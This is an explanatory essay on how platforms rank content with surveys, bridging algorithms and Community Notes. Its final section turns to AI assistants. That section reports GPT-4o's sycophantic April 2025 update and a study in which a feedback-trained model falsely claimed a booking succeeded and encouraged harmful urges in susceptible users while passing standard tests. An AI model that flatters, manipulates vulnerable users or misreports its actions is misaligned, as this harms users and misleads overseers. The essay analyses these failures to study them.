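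The predicted answer then becomes one more term in the ranking score. With X's weights, the photograph in the earlier example (post A) scored 0.120 and the opinion (post B) scored 0.235. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance of a favourable answer for A and 30% for B. Post A moves ahead once the weight on this prediction exceeds about 0.38, which is the 0.115 gap in score divided by the 0.3 gap in predicted probability. Someone still has to choose that weight, just as they do the weight on replies.

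Meta tested its model on more than 10 million users. High ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that more people kept coming back, but its post gives no figure.

In surveys, YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Cristos Goodrow, who had led the switch to watch time, explained on YouTube's blog in 2021 that the company counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. A model predicts the ratings of everyone who didn't answer, and YouTube withholds some real answers from the training data to check the predictions. Surveys can also reveal complaints that clicks don't show. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports that viewers told YouTube they saw the same recommendations too often, and that the company tested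 hard limits on repetition. Mozilla argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

In 2019, Facebook began asking users, "Is this post worth your time?" *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explains that the company combined the answers with facts about each post, such as its author, type and engagement so far, to predict which links people would find worthwhile. Three months later, it did the same for photos and videos. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced further questions about which posts people found inspiring and whether they wanted more or less of topics such as cooking or politics. Facebook kept engagement in the formula alongside the surveys, and Meta's explanation of its ranking still lists the "worth your time" predictions among many others.

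Gupta argued for surveys because people mostly answer them outside their immediate reaction to a post. In Kleinberg's terms, the reflective self is more likely to answer a later question. Kuaishou instead surveys viewers while the video is playing, to capture their immediate experience. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a box below the video with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" But a viewer could be satisfied with their nineteenth video and still wish they had stopped at the tenth.

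### What platform staff report

Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a one-day workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven platforms. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. At that correlation, a post with a predicted rating two standard deviations above average will, on average, get an actual rating only 0.4 standard deviations above.

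Even weak predictions can change a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

The clearest evidence of a trade-off between short-term engagement and long-term retention comes from experiments with quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who sees it. Facebook removed many of these scores, including penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with ads, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. An ordinary two-week A/B test judged on watch time would probably have rejected YouTube's change.

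It is less clear whether surveys improve retention. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with it, but not all their surveys did, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Since then, Li and colleagues have reported a seven-day test in two parts of a short-video platform. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, watch time by about half a percent in both, and a seven-day retention measure by 0.04%. This is some evidence that surveys help, but the gain in retention is tiny and a week is too short to show much about the long term.

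### Few answers, and not from everyone

Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, so it gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. In ordinary training, the data on clicks and watch time would outweigh these answers. Li and colleagues gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which the behavioural data can't overwrite, and added a separate training signal that pushes the main model towards the videos people said they were satisfied with.

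People who answer surveys also differ from people who don't. Suppose a company surveys 10,000 enthusiasts and 10,000 casual viewers, and 90% of the enthusiasts and 50% of the casual viewers are satisfied. If 4% of the enthusiasts and 1% of the casual viewers answer, the company gets 410 satisfied answers out of 500, or 82%, although the true figure is 70%. It can correct this by weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate, so that a casual viewer's answer counts four times as much as an enthusiast's.

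Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues applied this kind of correction at Google and report in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020) that ranking by the corrected predictions raised satisfaction in live tests. The correction works only for differences the company can observe. If annoyed casual viewers ignore the survey more often than satisfied ones, the corrected estimate will still be too high. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that A/B tests don't remove this bias either, because randomly assigned users still choose whether to answer.

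### Answers people think they should give

A user may say a documentary was worth their time because that seems like the right answer. Several workshop participants had found that asking users whether a post angers them gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. Researchers often use the second, indirect question because it lets people answer without admitting anything about themselves. But a person can correctly predict that a post will anger others without being angered by it.

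Politeness also pushes ratings toward the top of the scale. Participants said that it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 out of 5, and that "worth your time" was too low a bar to do much to separate good posts from very good ones. YouTube has used a scale with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which lets polite people give a positive rating and still show how much they liked something.

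### Satisfied with a falsehood

Ranking by users' answers can cause problems even when the answers are honest. Goodrow's example is a viewer who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences was less hostile mainly because it left out the users' political opponents.

YouTube's remedy is to promote authoritative videos on news and information and demote borderline ones, whatever ratings viewers give them. Human evaluators judge a video's accuracy, the harm it could cause and the speaker's reputation, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the catalogue. It would be hard to run a news feed responsibly without something like this, but it means the company ranks such videos partly by what its evaluators value.

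### When the answer becomes the target

Once a company ranks by predicted survey answers, those predictions become a proxy like any other, and many of the top items will be ones the model overrates. Creators can also adapt to the ranking. Survey answers are harder to manipulate than likes because creators can't choose which viewers get the survey. But if the model predicts a good answer partly from likes and comments, a creator who collects those can raise the prediction without making a better video.

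The usual check is to keep collecting real survey answers, as YouTube does, and compare them with the model's predictions. This can show that the predictions are wrong, but not that the survey question fails to measure what users value. For example, a channel could learn to make videos that people rate highly but regret watching a day later, and the predicted ratings would still be accurate.

Companies also choose the survey question. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. They cite former employees' claim that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. If the former employees are right, the survey served more to support a decision than to find out what users wanted, even if the demotions were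 sensible.

### Letting users set the weights

Users could instead choose the values themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the same list of 19 values as Epstein's study of X. The language model GPT-4o rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and each value had a weight between −1 and 1:

score = Σ (weight of the value × its strength in the post)

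Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A post about looking after a sick neighbour, rated 5 for caring, scores 5. A post boasting about a promotion, rated 6 for achievement and 4 for power, scores 3 − 4 = −1, so it ranks lower.

In the first of two experiments, 141 American X users compared pairs of feeds made from posts in their own "For You" feeds. One feed kept X's order, and the other ranked the posts by a single value that the participant had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 89.7% for caring, but no better than chance for not upsetting other people.

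In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. Combining values evidently makes a feed harder to recognize, even for the person who chose them.

Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06, where 1 means the same order). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this to show that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation isn't enough to show that, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. The experiments also tested whether people could recognize their chosen values in a feed, since the sliders wouldn't be useful otherwise. They didn't test whether people preferred that feed or would keep using it.

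Most people might never touch the sliders anyway. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users change ranking settings, apart from choosing whom to follow. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Whoever chose the sliders' default positions would therefore decide how most people's feeds were ranked.

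### Why retention usually decides

Cunningham and colleagues write that a company can use a metric as a term in the ranking formula, a test for deciding after a week or two whether to launch a change, a team's goal over six to twelve months, or a goal for the whole company. Predicted survey answers are usually a term in the formula, while daily users and revenue are goals for the whole company. Engineers then have a reason to give the predicted answers more weight only as long as this brings people back.

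This is partly a problem of measurement. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions", a huge change, raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. An internal document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations takes 160,000 answers per group. If 2% of people respond, the company has to show the survey to 8 million people in each group, whereas it records return visits for everyone.

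But retention is a poor substitute for benefit. In the table of videos, the user keeps coming back in the first four rows, although the benefit ranges from 20 down to 1. Some real users would quit earlier than others, so retention would fall more gradually, but it would still miss much of the lost benefit among those who stay.

Suppose the company in the fourth row starts asking people whether they wish they had stopped sooner, and demotes the videos that keep them watching against their better judgement. If this lowers p from 0.9 to 0, the user watches 10 videos instead of 19, gets a benefit of 10 instead of 1, and returns as often as before. A company that judges changes by retention would see no improvement, and one that also counts watch time would see it fall by almost half. Neither would have much commercial reason to keep asking the question, even if the answers were accurate.

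Companies have other reasons to demote content, and Cunningham and colleagues mention advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and ethics. For example, many advertisers refuse to appear next to borderline videos, so YouTube loses revenue when people watch them. Advertisers don't object when someone watches too many good videos, although European regulators and an American jury have begun to.

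## Ranking for agreement across groups

Surveys record each user's preferences separately, so a feed ranked by the answers can please people partly by hiding posts from their political opponents, as Milli and colleagues found. Bridging-based ranking instead favors content approved by people who usually disagree with one another.

In *Bridging Systems*, Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn (2023) treat ranking for agreement across groups as one of several ways to increase trust and understanding across social divides. They count "productive conflict" as a success and don't aim to make everyone agree. In a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, Ovadya gives the example of a Facebook that rewards posts for leading to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics. He hopes this would change what politicians and journalists write.

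To show a left-wing user right-wing posts, a bridging algorithm would pick ones that left-wing readers also tend to value. This differs from just showing people opposing views. If a platform added popular right-wing posts to the user's feed, some would be popular because they insult the left, and reading them is unlikely to make the user fonder of the right.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

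The best-known bridging system, Community Notes, evaluates notes on posts rather than ranking a feed. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch. Volunteers on X write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as not helpful (0), somewhat helpful (0.5) or helpful (1). X displays a note under the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

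Nobody asks the contributors for their point of view. The algorithm infers it from their ratings, using a model that *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, sets out:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept is high for people who rate everything generously. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale that the algorithm learns, which in practice resembles the political left-right spectrum. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model accounts for generous raters and partisanship.

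The leading entries in the Netflix competition used the same kind of model as Community Notes. For a film service, the product of the factors matters most, because it predicts who will like which film. Community Notes also estimates this product but rates a note by its intercept instead.

Take two invented notes, with the overall mean and the rater intercepts at zero:

| | Raters with factor +1 | Raters with factor −1 | Raw average | Note factor | Note intercept |
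|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 1.0 (90 raters) | 0.2 on average (10 raters) | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Note Q | 0.8 on average | 0.8 on average | 0.80 | 0 | 0.8 |

For note P, the intercept plus the factor must equal 1.0, and the intercept minus the factor must equal 0.2, so the intercept is 0.6 and the factor is 0.4. Note P wins a simple vote, but note Q has the higher intercept. The intercept here is halfway between the two groups' averages, so P's 10 critics count as much as its 90 supporters.

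The real algorithm also penalizes large intercepts and factors, a technique called regularization. In Twitter's 2022 version, the penalty was 0.15 times the square of an intercept but only 0.03 times the square of a factor, so the fitted model attributed ratings to partisanship where it could. If we add these penalties to the squared error of every rating in the example, P's intercept falls to 0.45 and Q's to 0.70. If only the 90 like-minded raters had seen a note and all rated it 1.0, its intercept would be 0.16.

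The threshold for display in that version was 0.40. P would narrowly pass in this example, but real ratings don't average zero, so some of the approval counted toward the note here would be counted in the overall mean instead. X has kept revising the system, and the explainer describes additional models for separate groups of contributors.

### Few notes, and late ones

By October 2024, contributors had proposed more than 1.28 million notes and submitted 78.8 million ratings, or about 62 per note. Roughly nine in ten proposed notes never appear on a post. Some are bad, but others have too few ratings or approval from only one side.

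When a note does appear, comparisons with similar posts that had none suggest that it cuts further reposts by almost half. Over the whole life of a post, the reduction is only around 12%, which would make sense if about three-quarters of the reposting happens before the note arrives. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* describes research by the think tank Demos on the British riots of summer 2024. Demos found that notes were largely invisible to users and concluded that they had failed to mitigate the false information that fuelled the crisis.

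In July 2025, X began letting AI programs propose notes, but human contributors still decide which ones appear. This should produce drafts sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait for ratings from both sides, and the same raters now have more drafts to review.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt community notes. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) explains that contributors must support each note with a link, and that the number of ratings a note needs depends on how often its raters usually disagree. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content policies, cites reports that Meta has more than 250,000 contributors and TikTok's claim that 80,000 people qualified for its version, Footnotes. The comment says outsiders can't check either figure because neither company publishes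 its data as X does.

Meta asked the Oversight Board about expanding the programme abroad. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* said that notes could improve discussion if they appeared fast enough and in sufficient numbers, but could be dangerous under repressive governments, in some elections and during conflicts. The Board did not evaluate how well notes work overall in the United States, and Meta had told it that data from the American trial were limited.

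### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A note affects one post, whereas a feed algorithm affects everything a user sees. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed people's feeds on X without the company's help. Earlier experiments that showed people more content from the other party had sometimes reduced polarization and sometimes increased it. Piccardi's team instead targeted hostile content from either party.

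In the summer of 2024, researchers recruited 1,256 American X users and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

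Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and those shown more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The first estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, but the opposite result in the second experiment makes a fluke less likely. Anger and sadness also changed while participants were reading, but not in the survey afterwards.

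The 2024 preprint by Piccardi and colleagues reports no statistically significant effect on engagement, but platforms may still have reason to refuse the change. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. The sample was too small to distinguish these differences from chance. A platform testing on millions of users could do so, and most companies would reject the change if it really reduced resharing by a third.

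This experiment demoted what divides people without identifying what they agree on, so it isn't bridging in the strict sense. A larger experiment tried both.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Three came from a competition among researchers. The team randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five or to a control group, and a browser extension altered their feeds from about two months before the 2024 election until early 2025. The outcome in the table is affective polarization, or how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's, measured in standard deviations.

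| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals side with conservative views, or the reverse | Not significant |
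| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones a language model expects average Democrats and Republicans both to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment, but that figure is for warmth towards the other party alone. In the Challenge, the gap shrank partly because people became cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

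The effect of Diverse Approval, the algorithm closest to Ovadya's idea, was not statistically significant. But the experiment was too small to conclude that it did worse than the others, and the estimates for all five algorithms were in the direction of less polarization. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all five were compared with the same control group, so an unusually polarized control group would have made every algorithm look effective. The researchers had also planned to examine ten outcomes. Even if no algorithm had any effect, ten independent outcomes would give a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. However, the researchers had committed in advance to combining the five groups, and the finding is consistent with Piccardi's.

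Two other outcomes changed. People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers don't know why X differed. If the result is right, X could have made its feed less polarizing while increasing the time people spent on it, so its existing ranking wasn't the best available even for engagement. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News, which reduced polarization the most, was among the worst for users' experience.

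*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's own account of the results, gives two reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people use social media most, and creators had no reason to adapt to a small test. The first reason is hard to dispute, but creators' adaptation could strengthen or weaken the effects, depending on whether they respond with more considerate posts or with posts that merely score well.

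### Whose agreement counts

The effect of bridging depends on which division the algorithm tries to bridge. An entry in the Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) contradicts Elon Musk's claim that Community Notes places users on several scales, and points to code that then supported only one. The algorithm learns this scale from the ratings, so in a country divided by religion, the scale might reflect religious differences. But it captures whichever division best explains how people rate notes, which isn't necessarily the one most likely to lead to violence.

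A single scale can also fail people whose main disagreement with other raters isn't captured by that scale. Suppose there are 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing raters, and each group includes five members of an ethnic minority. The minority raters give 0 to a note that insults them, and everyone else gives it 0.9. Both sides average 0.81, so without regularization that is the note's intercept, which is higher than note Q's. These ten critics have only a tenth of the influence because they are spread evenly along the scale, whereas note P's ten critics had half because they formed one end of it. A second scale would help, but only if the minority rates enough notes for the algorithm to detect the pattern.

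Views that are unpopular on both sides face a similar problem. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute asks whether bridging would amplify mainstream opinions at the expense of minority ones, and Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, objected to Ovadya's proposal soon after it appeared. A campaign for a right that most people still oppose would rank badly, however politely its supporters wrote. Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive rather than end it. Their algorithms that reward tone fit that aim better than those that reward approval, since an unpopular argument can be compassionate and well reasoned. Engagement ranking doesn't protect minorities either, but it lets them be heard by provoking people.

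Organized raters are a more practical worry. Suppose ten of note P's supporters pose as members of the other side and rate it 1.0. The average on that side rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which lifts P's intercept from 0.6 to 0.8, level with Q. Ten extra votes would barely have changed the raw average. The defence is that impostors are placed on the other side only if they rate many other notes the way that side does, which helps that side's notes. X also requires a verified phone number and an account more than six months old. These measures make an attack expensive, but a government may be willing to pay for one, and the Oversight Board raised concerns about coordinated disinformation networks.

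Agreement across groups doesn't prove that a note is correct. Both sides can share a mistake, and one side can reject a correct note because it embarrasses their candidate. Supporters can fairly answer that a fact-checker whom half the audience distrusts won't persuade that half either. Both problems justify using notes alongside other methods. Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* reads the Board's opinion as a warning that the design may be unsuitable as a platform's main tool against misinformation. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* states that the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, whether or not contributors agree about it.

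### A bridging score as a shipping metric

None of these experiments shows what would happen if a company ran thousands of A/B tests and shipped the changes that raised its feed's average bridging score. The likely results follow from how the score works.

The easiest way to raise the score would be to remove politics, because both sides like kitten photographs. A company could prevent this by scoring only political posts, much as Diverse Approval replaced political posts with other political posts. Selection would then favour whatever both parties like, including attacks on people they both dislike. Nobody would have to propose promoting such attacks, because a change that happened to promote them would win its test, just as the insulting note beat note Q. The score would also rise if the most partisan users on both sides left the platform, since the remaining users would agree more. Krueger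 and colleagues built a similar incentive into their simulated news site.

As with predicted survey answers, selection would also exploit the errors of any model that estimates the score. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward nuance, but dropped their classifier for it after inspecting its picks and finding that it mostly responded to comment length. A company that watched only the score would have promoted longer comments and recorded an increase in nuance. Community Notes could face a similar problem if developers trained AI note writers on which drafts pass the threshold. The AI writers would learn to write what raters on both sides accept, whether or not it was the most accurate correction.

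One real advantage of a bridging score over engagement is that creators can't raise it by exciting their own side. It would need guardrails for accuracy, users' experience and the treatment of smaller groups, and a company would have to want to use it. In the Challenge, four of the five algorithms appeared to reduce time spent on Facebook and Reddit, so they would probably have failed a test based on time spent there.

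Some of the Challenge's researchers are now building feeds for Bluesky, a social network where people can choose feeds made by outside developers. These feeds don't have to win a platform's A/B test, but they still have to attract users, and participants in the experiment liked their altered feeds slightly less.

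## What carries over to general AI assistants

A general AI assistant writes each answer from scratch instead of ranking items in a catalogue, but companies train and test assistants in much the same way as recommenders. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT.

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Someone at OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts, just as someone at X decides how much a reply counts.

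That is the inner loop. In the outer loop, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and combine the promising ones into a new model. They run automated evaluations on it, have expert testers try it, and give it to a small share of users in an A/B test. The test compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage.

Suppose a user asks what ChatGPT thinks of a weak business plan, and the reward is

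reward = main score + w × probability of a thumbs-up

Suppose training rewards an answer for its main score plus w times its chance of a thumbs-up. For example, a candid answer might have a main score of 0.8 and a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one has 0.7 and 80%. Training favours the candid answer when w is zero and the flattering one when w exceeds 0.5, although nobody asked for flattery and the main scores haven't changed.

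### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI said the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

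By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, the company explained more fully that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The automated evaluations and the A/B test had both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the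 update.

OpenAI called this the wrong decision and changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, to let some volunteers try new models early and to announce even subtle updates.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back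 to it daily. Return rates had become an important measure by then, although some staff had asked in 2023 why it mattered whether people used the product.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But the employees' account makes OpenAI's decision look worse, because it means the company overruled a specific diagnosis and not just a vague impression. Some of the employees spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't easily check what they said. The two accounts agree that users liked HH in the A/B test, that testers had doubts, and that OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight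 in training.

HH wasn't the first version with this problem. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the "last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. One of them, which staff called GG, was the March version that OpenAI had just restored. It had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI didn't want to lose. GG was probably also the control in HH's A/B test. If so, the test could only compare HH with a model that was already sycophantic.

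### Do people prefer worse advice?

Rewarding thumbs-up ratings would do little harm if people preferred good advice to flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested which they prefer. The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

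Cheng and her colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, those whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions.

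The other two experiments used written scenarios. Participants' judgement of the conflict did not differ significantly according to whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether they believed it came from a person or an AI. Giving a sycophantic assistant a cooler tone or a warning label is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

No group received neutral advice, because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement, so we can't tell from the experiments whether endorsement made people more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to apologize. Nobody knows who was at fault in the live conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. These objections matter less for deciding what to train on. People gave higher ratings to answers that took their side, so a company that trains on such ratings should expect its model to take users' sides more often.

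The participants only said they would return, but if the employees' account of HH is right, users do come back more often to a sycophantic model. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies therefore have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. The April rollback is partly a counterexample, because OpenAI responded to complaints within days. But those complaints were about blatant flattery, and OpenAI restored the less blatant March version as the default.

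### Training on simulated feedback

Several months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on users' ratings can do. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to simulated users, and a language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the small model on these ratings and repeated the process.

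In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to question whether the user should travel at all. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage the urge.

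Most real people wouldn't reward such advice, so Williams and his colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users rewarded it. The model still learned to give these users harmful encouragement, while it advised nearly everyone else appropriately. It identified these users by hints about their character, such as signs that they depended too much on the chatbot.

A small calculation shows why this strategy gets the best ratings, and why a company might not notice it. Suppose ordinary users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while for the susceptible 2% the figures are 20% and 90%:

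| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for the susceptible only | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 80.2% |

In an A/B test against the sound adviser, the targeting model would raise approval by 1.8%, an excellent result by recommender companies' standards. The company couldn't tell from the average that the whole gain came from harming one user in fifty.

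This problem arises more easily than the steering in simulated recommenders, where short-sighted models usually couldn't find an incentive to change users' tastes over time. An assistant only has to recognize which users will reward bad advice now, and it can learn this from training on immediate ratings.

The remedies in the study worked only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Williams and his colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it mainly stopped the false claims of success, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training, and no change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

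The main weakness here is that the users were simulated, so the researchers decided what those users would reward. They admit that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce targeting when a small minority of users rewards it, but they don't show how many real people would reward it or what real people would reward. OpenAI's update confirmed one premise, that a large company would train its assistant directly on users' ratings.

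### What the A/B test could have caught

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend, so it wasn't a slow effect like ads blindness. OpenAI didn't publish the length of its A/B test in either post, but the test probably failed more because of what it measured than because it was too short. Flattery raised the ratings, just as a bug that ruined Bing's results raised the number of searches.

There is some evidence of slower harm. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, although this may be because lonely people use it more. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, which tests of single answers would miss. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people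 had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases can't establish how often ChatGPT was the cause.

Harms this rare are hard to detect in a small test. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. If an update raised this to 0.08%, it would affect another 80,000 people, but detecting the change would take about 1.2 million users per group, by the rule of thumb for A/B tests used earlier. The company would also have to look for such signs, which OpenAI wasn't yet doing in the spring of 2025.

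OpenAI did select among variants, since HH won against other candidates. But Bing ran thousands of tests a year, whereas OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Unlike the product in the calculation with 1,000 tests, GPT-4o got much worse in a single launch, after changes that had looked fine separately. The sudden decline made the problem easier to see and reverse.

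### The record since the rollback

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. OpenAI says it reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. Protests from users who missed GPT-4o led OpenAI to keep it available to paying subscribers. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων* reports that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company retired it in February 2026. About 800,000 people, or 0.1% of customers, were still using it.

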